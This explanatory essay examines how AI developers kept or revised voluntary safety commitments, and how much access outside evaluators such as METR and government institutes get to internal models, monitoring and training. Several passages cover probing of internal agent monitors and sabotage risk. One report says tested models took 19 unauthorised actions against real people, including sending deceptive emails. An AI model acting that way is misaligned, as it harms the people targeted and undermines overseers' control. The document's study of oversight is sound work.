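The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is one of the easiest to check because it was due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Most of the large American developers met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. Cohere, G42 and Naver also had frameworks by then.

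xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened. It covered only future models that were not yet in development, and xAI said that it would finish a revised version within three months. The final version appeared in August, more than three months after that second deadline. Mistral and Zhipu were among the signers that had published nothing comparable by the time of the summit. None of the late companies faced a penalty.

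Writing a document costs little, however, and a company that meets such a deadline has mainly shown that it is organised. A safety report due at the moment of release can cost more, because waiting for it may hold up a product. In 2025 three developers released models without one:

- **Google** opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. It described the first release as experimental.
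- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, its usual form of safety report. It said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need one.
- **xAI** released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, in July without a safety report, and published a model card in August.

Google and OpenAI both relied on a definition. The 2023 commitment on reporting covered only "significant" releases, another word that each company could interpret for itself. OpenAI's decision is easier to defend because it had already released stronger models, and a weaker one probably adds less risk. Google's model was among the most capable in the world when people started using it, and calling it "experimental" did not change its capabilities. xAI had even less of an excuse because Grok 4 was its flagship model.

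These cases are small, and none of them shows that a model was dangerous, but Google and xAI did launch models before the paperwork that was supposed to accompany them. Northlake faced the same kind of choice.

### When a company rewrites its own rule

A developer can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. Sometimes it should change the rule, because people wrote the early frameworks about models that didn't exist yet and are unlikely to have got everything right. Four questions help to distinguish a revision based on new knowledge from one made because the rule had begun to limit the developer.

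1. **Timing.** Did the company change the rule while it was still far from applying, or when a particular model was about to trigger it?
2. **Notice.** Did the company announce the change and publish the old text beside the new, or did outsiders have to find it?
3. **Reasons.** Has the company learned that the rule doesn't reduce risk, or only that following it would be expensive? An argument that the company already knew when it made the promise is a weak reason for dropping it.
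4. **Outside agreement.** Did anyone whom management doesn't control have to approve the change?

A company can do well on all of the first three and still be free to do as it likes. Only the fourth bears directly on whether it is constrained.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

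The argument for such a clause is that one company's caution achieves less once a rival has released a system that poses the same danger. OpenAI also disclosed the exception in advance, which is better than inventing one during a crisis. But the clause makes part of the framework conditional, and OpenAI alone decides whether a rival's system is risky enough and whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

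More is known about Anthropic's revisions, because it keeps a public log of them. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) itself reported that it had fallen short of its Responsible Scaling Policy in several ways. One set of evaluations had finished three days past the required three-month interval. After this lapse, Anthropic loosened the rule, extending the interval to six months in the new version of the policy. It explained that more time would produce better tests, which is plausible.

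The timing of a change in May 2025 was worse, because Anthropic narrowed a security requirement in the same month that it had to start meeting it. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter ones for more capable models. That month Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into operation for the first time. It also amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and perhaps no company could have met it. Anthropic described the change in its log as "a minor revision".

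### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 drew the most criticism. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

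Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix contains promises that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

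Anthropic gave three main reasons.

The first is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. This new knowledge is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but it doesn't explain why a company should stop promising to pause when a model crosses one.

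The second is that governments had moved slowly and American politics had turned against regulation. The third is that a single company might be unable to put the highest safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". But Anthropic also said it had recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would help by the time it needed to. Since then, it had mostly learned that this help wasn't coming.

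All three rely on the usual argument for conditional promises, that a careful developer which stops alone lets careless ones set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument may be correct, but a promise to pause regardless of rivals matters only when rivals are racing, and they already were in 2023.

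Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it didn't abandon a pause that was already due. It conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". But the rule was getting close to applying. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model fell below one threshold for automating AI research, while warning that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult".

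Anthropic does well on giving notice. It published the new policy with a long explanation and kept the old versions online. But it published the policy on the day the change took effect, so outsiders had no time to object beforehand. Anthropic also didn't need any regulator, customer or evaluator to agree to the change.

Anthropic's revisions increased monitoring but constrained the company less. In place of the dropped commitment, it promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". For its most capable models, it will also need an outside review of the risk report. Two months later, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. By then it had also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks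 this appropriate, as any company is.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no safety commitment from an AI company is worth anything, which goes too far, since Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards that its earlier policy required. But the narrower complaint is hard to dispute, because people relied on a promise that Anthropic has since dropped. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

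The criticism returned in November 2026. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center named the dropped pause commitments among its main charges.

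*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Signers with such different views presumably don't agree on what Anthropic should have done instead, and a few founded or run other AI companies. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence about the promise itself, and the texts of the policy are much better evidence. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, which Anthropic explained at length, but it fits the footnote of May 2025 better.

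Amodei had already answered some of this in October, when he replied in public to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed nine criticisms of Anthropic, including the February revision. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei defended the revision as necessary flexibility and listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including supporting California's AI law, using strict filters against biological misuse and delaying a model called Mythos.

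If Anthropic gave up as much through those decisions as he says, they are good evidence that its managers care about safety, but most of the decisions were the managers' own choices rather than constraints on them. Support for a binding law is different, because a law applies even if the managers later change their minds.

Other developers besides Anthropic have removed limits on themselves. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The bans lasted while there was little military business to lose, and all four companies lifted them as that business grew, though they may have sincerely changed their minds about defence work.

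Checking promises this way could punish the wrong company. Anthropic made an unusually explicit promise to pause and published each change to it, so critics have a lot to quote. A developer that never promised to pause may look more consistent because it had no such promise to break. A fair comparison has to record what each company originally offered as well as what it took back. On pausing alone, Anthropic is now closer to rivals that had always kept the decision for themselves.

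## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Anyone can check whether a company published a safety report on time. But outsiders can't check how Northlake uses an unreleased model, or whether it really ran the tests it describes, without access to evidence on Northlake's computers. Usually the company decides how much access to give.

Access runs roughly from what a customer sees to what an employee sees:

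| What the outsider gets | What it can establish | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public product | How the released system behaves with its safeguards on | Unreleased models, and how the company decided to release this one |
| A model shortly before release | Whether customers are about to get something dangerous | Earlier internal use, and any version the company did not submit |
| A model with safeguards reduced and its raw reasoning visible | What the model can do when no filter stops it | How staff use the model, and how the company trained it |
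| Internal documents and answers to questions | Whether the company's own argument for safety holds up | Documents the company did not offer |
| Internal models, with information about their use | Risks from models that no customer has seen | Whether the company's account of its own practices is complete |
| A desk, a company laptop and internal accounts | Whether daily practice matches written policy | Whatever the accounts don't open, and whatever happens after the evaluator leaves |

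An evaluator with a kind of access near the bottom of the table doesn't necessarily have the kinds listed above it. CAISI has tested unreleased models with the safeguards off, which a tester can do without reading the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. METR has read confidential Anthropic documents, but the models they described had already been on sale for months.

Who picks the material also matters. Suppose Northlake has logs of 1,000 tasks its agents carried out inside the company, and in 20 of them an agent did something it shouldn't have. An evaluator who picks 100 logs at random has about an 88% chance of getting at least one of the 20. If Northlake picks the 100, the chance could be zero, and the evaluator can't calculate it. In both cases the evaluator could truthfully report having read 100 internal logs.

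### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend on how much access the auditor has and how much the auditor must take on trust.

- **AAL-1** was the peak of practice when they wrote. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. At Northlake, the auditor would test the new model and read whatever Northlake handed over, while assuming that the documents were accurate and that the tested model was the one on sale.
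- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. If Northlake claimed that only 50 employees could use an unreleased model, the auditor might compare the claim with the login records.
- **AAL-3** continues in the same direction. Auditors would take still less for granted as they examined the company's systems, processes and risks.
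- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. At Northlake they would have to be confident that no second, undisclosed model was in training somewhere, which presumably means accounting for what all of Northlake's chips had been doing.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A company that hasn't had an AAL-4 audit therefore hasn't refused one, because no auditor could carry it out. But Brundage and colleagues also ask the leading companies to help pilot the methods, and a company can accept or decline that request today.

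An audit can also go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. This is probably the best argument for giving evaluators continued access between releases.

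### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI mainly test models, often in versions that customers can't get. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that in July the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key filters against cyberattacks switched off.

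Switching off the filters helps a tester work out why a model failed a task. If Northlake's model doesn't break into a server, it may lack the skill, or a filter may have blocked the attempt. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because they could run the model without the filters.

Testing a model by itself can mislead evaluators. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that an agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness. EconoTimes reported that a weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one. A government tester who gets the model without the harness the company's engineers use could therefore underestimate what the model does inside the company.

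The United States added a second arrangement in August 2026. On 4 August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models before release. The administration decided not to publish it. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who were briefed, and Nolan gives these terms:

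- The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. According to one of her sources, it clearly defines neither of the last two terms.
- A developer may hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release.
- The developer should submit a version as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than an early checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through training.
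- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. A presidential order in June had already left it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count, and allowed the tests behind that decision to be classified.

Nolan mentions no access to company records or staff. The government appears to have set the scope, but the developer chooses whether to submit anything.

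The preference for a near-final version fixes one weakness of METR's 2023 work, because METR never had access to the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. But it also means that reviewers start late, when training is almost over and the developer may already have used the model internally for weeks.

One reported term could limit a company's use of its own model. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs every access, and Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models." Nolan takes this to mean that the company's staff might lose some access while the government tests the model. If she is right, this would be a real but short constraint, and the company could still use the model freely until it submitted it.

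Some of the tests are secret for good reason, since a published test of whether a model can help build a weapon might teach attackers something, and developers could train their models to pass it. Those reasons don't explain why the definition of a covered model is secret too. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a company that says it took part submitted every model it should have. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit in Washington, objected that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work.

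Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had nearly the opposite complaint. He expects the framework to become a licensing regime run out of public view. Companies would then find it hard to refuse review, which would limit them more than the word "voluntary" suggests. Smaller developers have a related worry. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, and customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed.

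### Reading a company's own argument

Testers who see only a model have to guess why its developer thinks it is safe. In 2025, Anthropic let METR examine the reasoning in a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a catastrophe later. METR published its assessment in October as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

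METR received several documents that the public did not:

- the full report, without redactions
- a draft critique of the report by an internal Anthropic team
- sample data from earlier tests of the models' alignment
- the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, because METR expected its conclusions to depend on them. It had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. METR then asked Anthropic follow-up questions, including how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and how much more computation had gone into one model than another. Anthropic answered some in writing and others in calls, and METR interviewed key employees.

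Anthropic set the main question by writing the report, and METR chose what to probe. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR agreed that the risk was low.

Access of this kind lets an outsider find gaps in an argument, which is hard to do from the product alone. It helps much less if the company hides things, because the company supplies the documents and the answers. Both models were also already public, so the review could not have delayed their launch.

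METR has since reviewed several more Anthropic reports. For the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, an internal review, and some results of Anthropic's own monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR also received the questions from an internal survey on how staff use the models, and details of the follow-up. For the August 2026 report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other non-public data.

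### Internal models at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) is the best source for comparing companies, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same exercise. It covered the period from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going.

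METR's assessment covered each company as a whole and wasn't tied to a launch, so it could include models that a company never meant to sell.

METR and company staff worked out the process together because they had no template. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the non-public information METR could use. The companies received a draft of the industry-wide report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

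METR says this involved more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations did. Its breadth looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but the companies supplied the information about their own practices.

METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Which companies return, and whether they give up the right to leave silently, will be better evidence than the pilot was, because the companies have now seen what METR concluded about rogue deployments, which they could not have known in February.

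### Working inside the company

METR tried short stays at AI companies before any evaluator was permanently based at one. METR's *Updates* include a March 2026 account of a stay at Anthropic, during which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's internal agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the work. In October, METR published an account of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

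In three weeks, outside evaluators can test one system intensively, but they can't watch a model go from training to release or learn what people do when a deadline approaches.

Anthropic announced a longer arrangement on 15 October 2026, a month after Amodei promised it. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes. A Ukrainian news article on the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

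Amodei's September pledge describes the access as ongoing. Under the pledge, the evaluators are to check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and the processes that train them.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, such as details about computing power and training. It would rather show those details to evaluators, who can then publish their conclusions and some of the evidence.

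An embedded team can learn things that a company would seldom think to put in a risk report. For example, if Northlake's policy requires two people to approve every new internal use of a model, an evaluator working in its office may notice, or hear from employees over lunch, that the second person always clicks "approve" within a minute.

A risk team's access is still limited. The team may not see the board's papers, or the emails in which executives decide when to launch. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR, which is weaker than requiring them to answer. And six people can't follow everything a large developer does. Before the team started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff for the job.

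Besides METR, Anthropic names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says it is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. More evaluators would help with the staffing problem if they had comparable access.

### What the other developers have done since

On the public record, OpenAI comes closest to Anthropic. It joined the pilot, let METR evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June, and then allowed the three-week exercise, in which outsiders worked on its internal monitoring, a sensitive part of any developer's defences. But the exercise was temporary, and a standing team would be stronger evidence that OpenAI accepts outside monitoring.

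Google and Meta gave METR their best internal models in the pilot, so neither company objects in principle to showing unreleased models to an outsider. METR's *Updates*, which run to early November, list no stay inside either company. The companies may have made arrangements with other evaluators or kept their arrangements private.

There is less evidence for xAI. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not xAI, as past partners in its pilot risk assessments. xAI did agree to government testing by CAISI in May 2026, so it has accepted some outside access, but testing a model reveals little about how xAI uses it internally.

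This comparison is limited because nearly all the detailed evidence comes from one evaluator and the companies that chose to work with it. All six signers of the White House accord must hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The terms of those contracts, if published, will show more about Google, Meta and xAI than is known now.

### Security and trade secrets

Companies have serious reasons to keep outsiders away from their most sensitive material, and recent events support some of them.

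An evaluator can be easier to break into than the company it evaluates, and a spy who wanted the secrets of several AI companies might well start with a nonprofit that works with all of them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gives software access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

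The tests can also do damage. Nolan reported that during the UK institute's July tests, the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately turned the filters off. It is now adding network controls and real-time monitoring.

A third worry is that evaluators could carry ideas from one developer to another. METR has worked with five competing companies, and someone who knows how one of them trains its models could reveal details to another, even unintentionally.

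Evaluators can reduce these risks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors. (The auditors would then have to trust the summary, so this only works if they can check how the system produces it.)

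Embedding evaluators in a company may be more secure than the older methods. When evaluators work on the company's own laptops, the company can log what they open, and fewer confidential files need to leave its network. The security objection to sending outsiders a copy of the weights is much stronger than the objection to letting them work on site.

The trade-secret objection is mostly about publication. In the 2025 review, METR agreed that the details Anthropic had withheld from the public would plausibly help its competitors. But METR had read them, so it could still judge the argument. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, to possible buyers and to the security firms they hire to attack their systems. An AI company that does all this would need to explain why a safety evaluator is different.

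A developer could object that details of how to train a frontier model are unusually valuable and easy to remember. That is a fair argument for keeping evaluation teams small, and perhaps for a waiting period before an evaluator moves to a rival. Deep access also takes staff time, which is a bigger burden for a small company than for Google. But neither concern justifies refusing access altogether, at least for the largest companies. Anthropic gave six people access even though it has as much to lose from a leak as its competitors do.

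### Five questions to ask about access

When a developer announces that outsiders have "deep access", the following questions help to find out what that means.

1. **Can evaluators examine models that are still in training?** The August framework asks for models that are nearly ready to launch. The four companies in the pilot shared their most capable internal models, which may have been finished already. A useful answer would say how long before the end of training the evaluators first got in.

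2. **Can they see how the company trains its models?** A good score on a safety test may mean that the model is safe, or that training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell which from the benchmark results that companies report. Someone who can see which behaviour the training rewarded has a better chance. Anthropic's pledge covers the training process explicitly, but it will take published findings to show how much METR sees in practice.

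3. **Does the access cover internal deployment?** Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all accepted some scrutiny here, through the pilot. The remaining issue is whether evaluators can look at records of internal use for themselves or have to rely on the company's description.

4. **Can evaluators interview staff without a manager present?** METR interviewed key Anthropic employees in 2025, but "interviews" can mean many things. The company may choose the employees, send a lawyer to listen or find out afterwards who said what. In the same review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report. A company may not know the answer to that question, and it has an obvious reason not to volunteer a bad one. Evaluators should be able to put it to employees in private, and the employees need some protection if they answer.

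5. **Can the company withdraw the access whenever it likes?** Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because, he argues, METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He is right about the difference, since a bank can't send its examiners home. But Anthropic announced its arrangement publicly, so ending it would at least attract attention, whereas a company could have left the spring pilot without anyone outside noticing. A contract with a fixed term, which the company could not cut short after an unwelcome finding, would be much better evidence that it accepts being watched when it would rather not be.

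## Who pays the evaluators and who controls what they publish

Evaluators with excellent access can still leave the public badly informed. They may soften their conclusions without being asked, because they depend on the developer for money, future access or friendships. Or they may write a frank report but have to let the developer remove important parts before publication.

An evaluator's independence matters most when the findings suit the company, because dependence mainly makes favorable findings less reliable. Suppose one in five of Northlake's models has a serious flaw. A frank evaluator reports nine out of ten of these flaws, a timid one reports only half, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean report from the frank evaluator, the chance that the model has a flaw falls from 20% to about 2% (0.02 / 0.82). After a clean report from the timid one, it falls only to about 11% (0.10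 / 0.90). If either evaluator reports a flaw, the flaw is real.

Redaction prevents readers from checking how the evaluator got from the evidence to the conclusion, whether the findings are favorable or unfavorable. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 raises both problems, and METR was unusually open about them.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. Faster improvement leaves less time to notice a problem before the next model arrives.

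The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. Its staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, and used them mostly to analyse the data.

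Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that METR got more than it had expected, including test scores for unreleased models and the date a model became available to most employees. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

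| What METR estimated | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Growth in the score since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
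| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speed-up.

Anthropic's pace might have barely increased or nearly tripled, based on the benchmark scores alone. Most of the team settled on a factor of about two, partly because of other evidence, much of which readers can't see.

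In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR also helped by treating this more dramatic-looking evidence as very loose, since ten quick experiments may still produce nothing useful.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, and Brinsa notes that METR kept sole control of both its conclusions and its methods. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that Anthropic can't veto the embedded team's published risk analyses either.

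Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. It also kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings by the embedded team, according to EconoTimes.

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main kinds that it had to leave out:

- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement that comes from better methods and not from more computing power
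- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

The redacted details are close to what a sceptical reader would ask for first. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, because a rival could save a lot of money by knowing which methods had worked and where Anthropic was stuck. But an outsider would need to read a redacted passage to know whether it could help a rival, so the explanation is as hard to check as the evidence.

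METR could say where a redaction affected its findings. This right matters because, without it, readers might have assumed the published evidence was complete. METR (2026) had likewise told readers that five passages were missing from Anthropic's public sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, but that was a much smaller gap than withholding most of the evidence behind a conclusion.

The terms can differ even for the same evaluator and company. Two months before the November assessment, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's own safety report. METR disclosed this arrangement at the top of the page, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, if any.

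A developer can also influence a report by cancelling part of the assessment. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic called off a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check could have tested whether Anthropic's use of computing power matched what it says about safety. The public knows about the cancellation only because METR disclosed it, and a less candid evaluator could have left it out without readers noticing.

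### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The assessment also let METR compare a public statement with its private version. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa reports that the version METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators.

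The figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure research progress that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

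In Anthropic's partial defence, it believed that the true figure was probably lower, and by writing "yet" it warned readers that the factor might soon reach two. It also gave METR the document that exposed the difference, which makes it unlikely that the company was determined to hide the estimate.

Even so, the public had only the firmer wording for about three months. Anthropic had left out its own doubt, and readers could not have detected the omission from the public report alone.

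It is less clear how unwelcome the main finding was. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR published, and some investors may like that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before. METR's criticism of the August wording is better evidence of independence, because Anthropic had little to gain from it.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. He gave the company a week to hand it over or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

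Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. She gave one explanation for all the redactions, saying that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

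White gives two reasons for secrecy. Withholding commercially sensitive information protects Anthropic, while keeping other developers from speeding up might protect everyone, if Amodei is right that the industry is moving too fast. A figure could be sensitive for both reasons, but a company that benefits from secrecy isn't the best judge of whether the public benefits too.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed his request. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

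Byrne has the better argument on this point. METR's staff have read the material, so Anthropic already accepts that some outsiders can see it without passing it to competitors. A committee that has to judge the risks to the country has at least as good a reason to see it.

Anthropic could reasonably worry that the copy would not stay confidential. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from the head of a software company who was visiting London. It then published about 250 pages of them, although a California court had sealed them. Other countries' parliaments might ask for the same access. Anthropic could partly address the confidentiality concern by letting a few committee members read the report in a supervised room without taking copies.

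Outsiders will learn more from Anthropic's answer to the second request than from its answer to the first. If Anthropic refuses again, it can no longer justify the refusal only by citing the harm that publication would do.

No other developer has had to make this decision, because METR hasn't published a comparable assessment of research acceleration at OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, so committees have no unredacted version to request. Anthropic shouldn't be judged more harshly than companies that never let anyone gather the evidence. But its conduct shows that a legislature may learn little from an assessment that a company arranges voluntarily.

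### Fees, tokens and a billion-dollar partner

Anthropic's published criteria require evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, meaning that they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR does well on the financial part, since it charges no fees. The operational part is harder, because METR uses the tokens it gets from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so accepting millions of dollars' worth of them isn't so different from accepting money. If a company stopped supplying tokens, METR would have to pay for them or do less of the work that uses them.

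Access to companies probably matters more to METR than free tokens do, because without access no amount of donor money would let it repeat the assessment. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

Public funding doesn't guarantee that a government evaluator can test a company's model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute.

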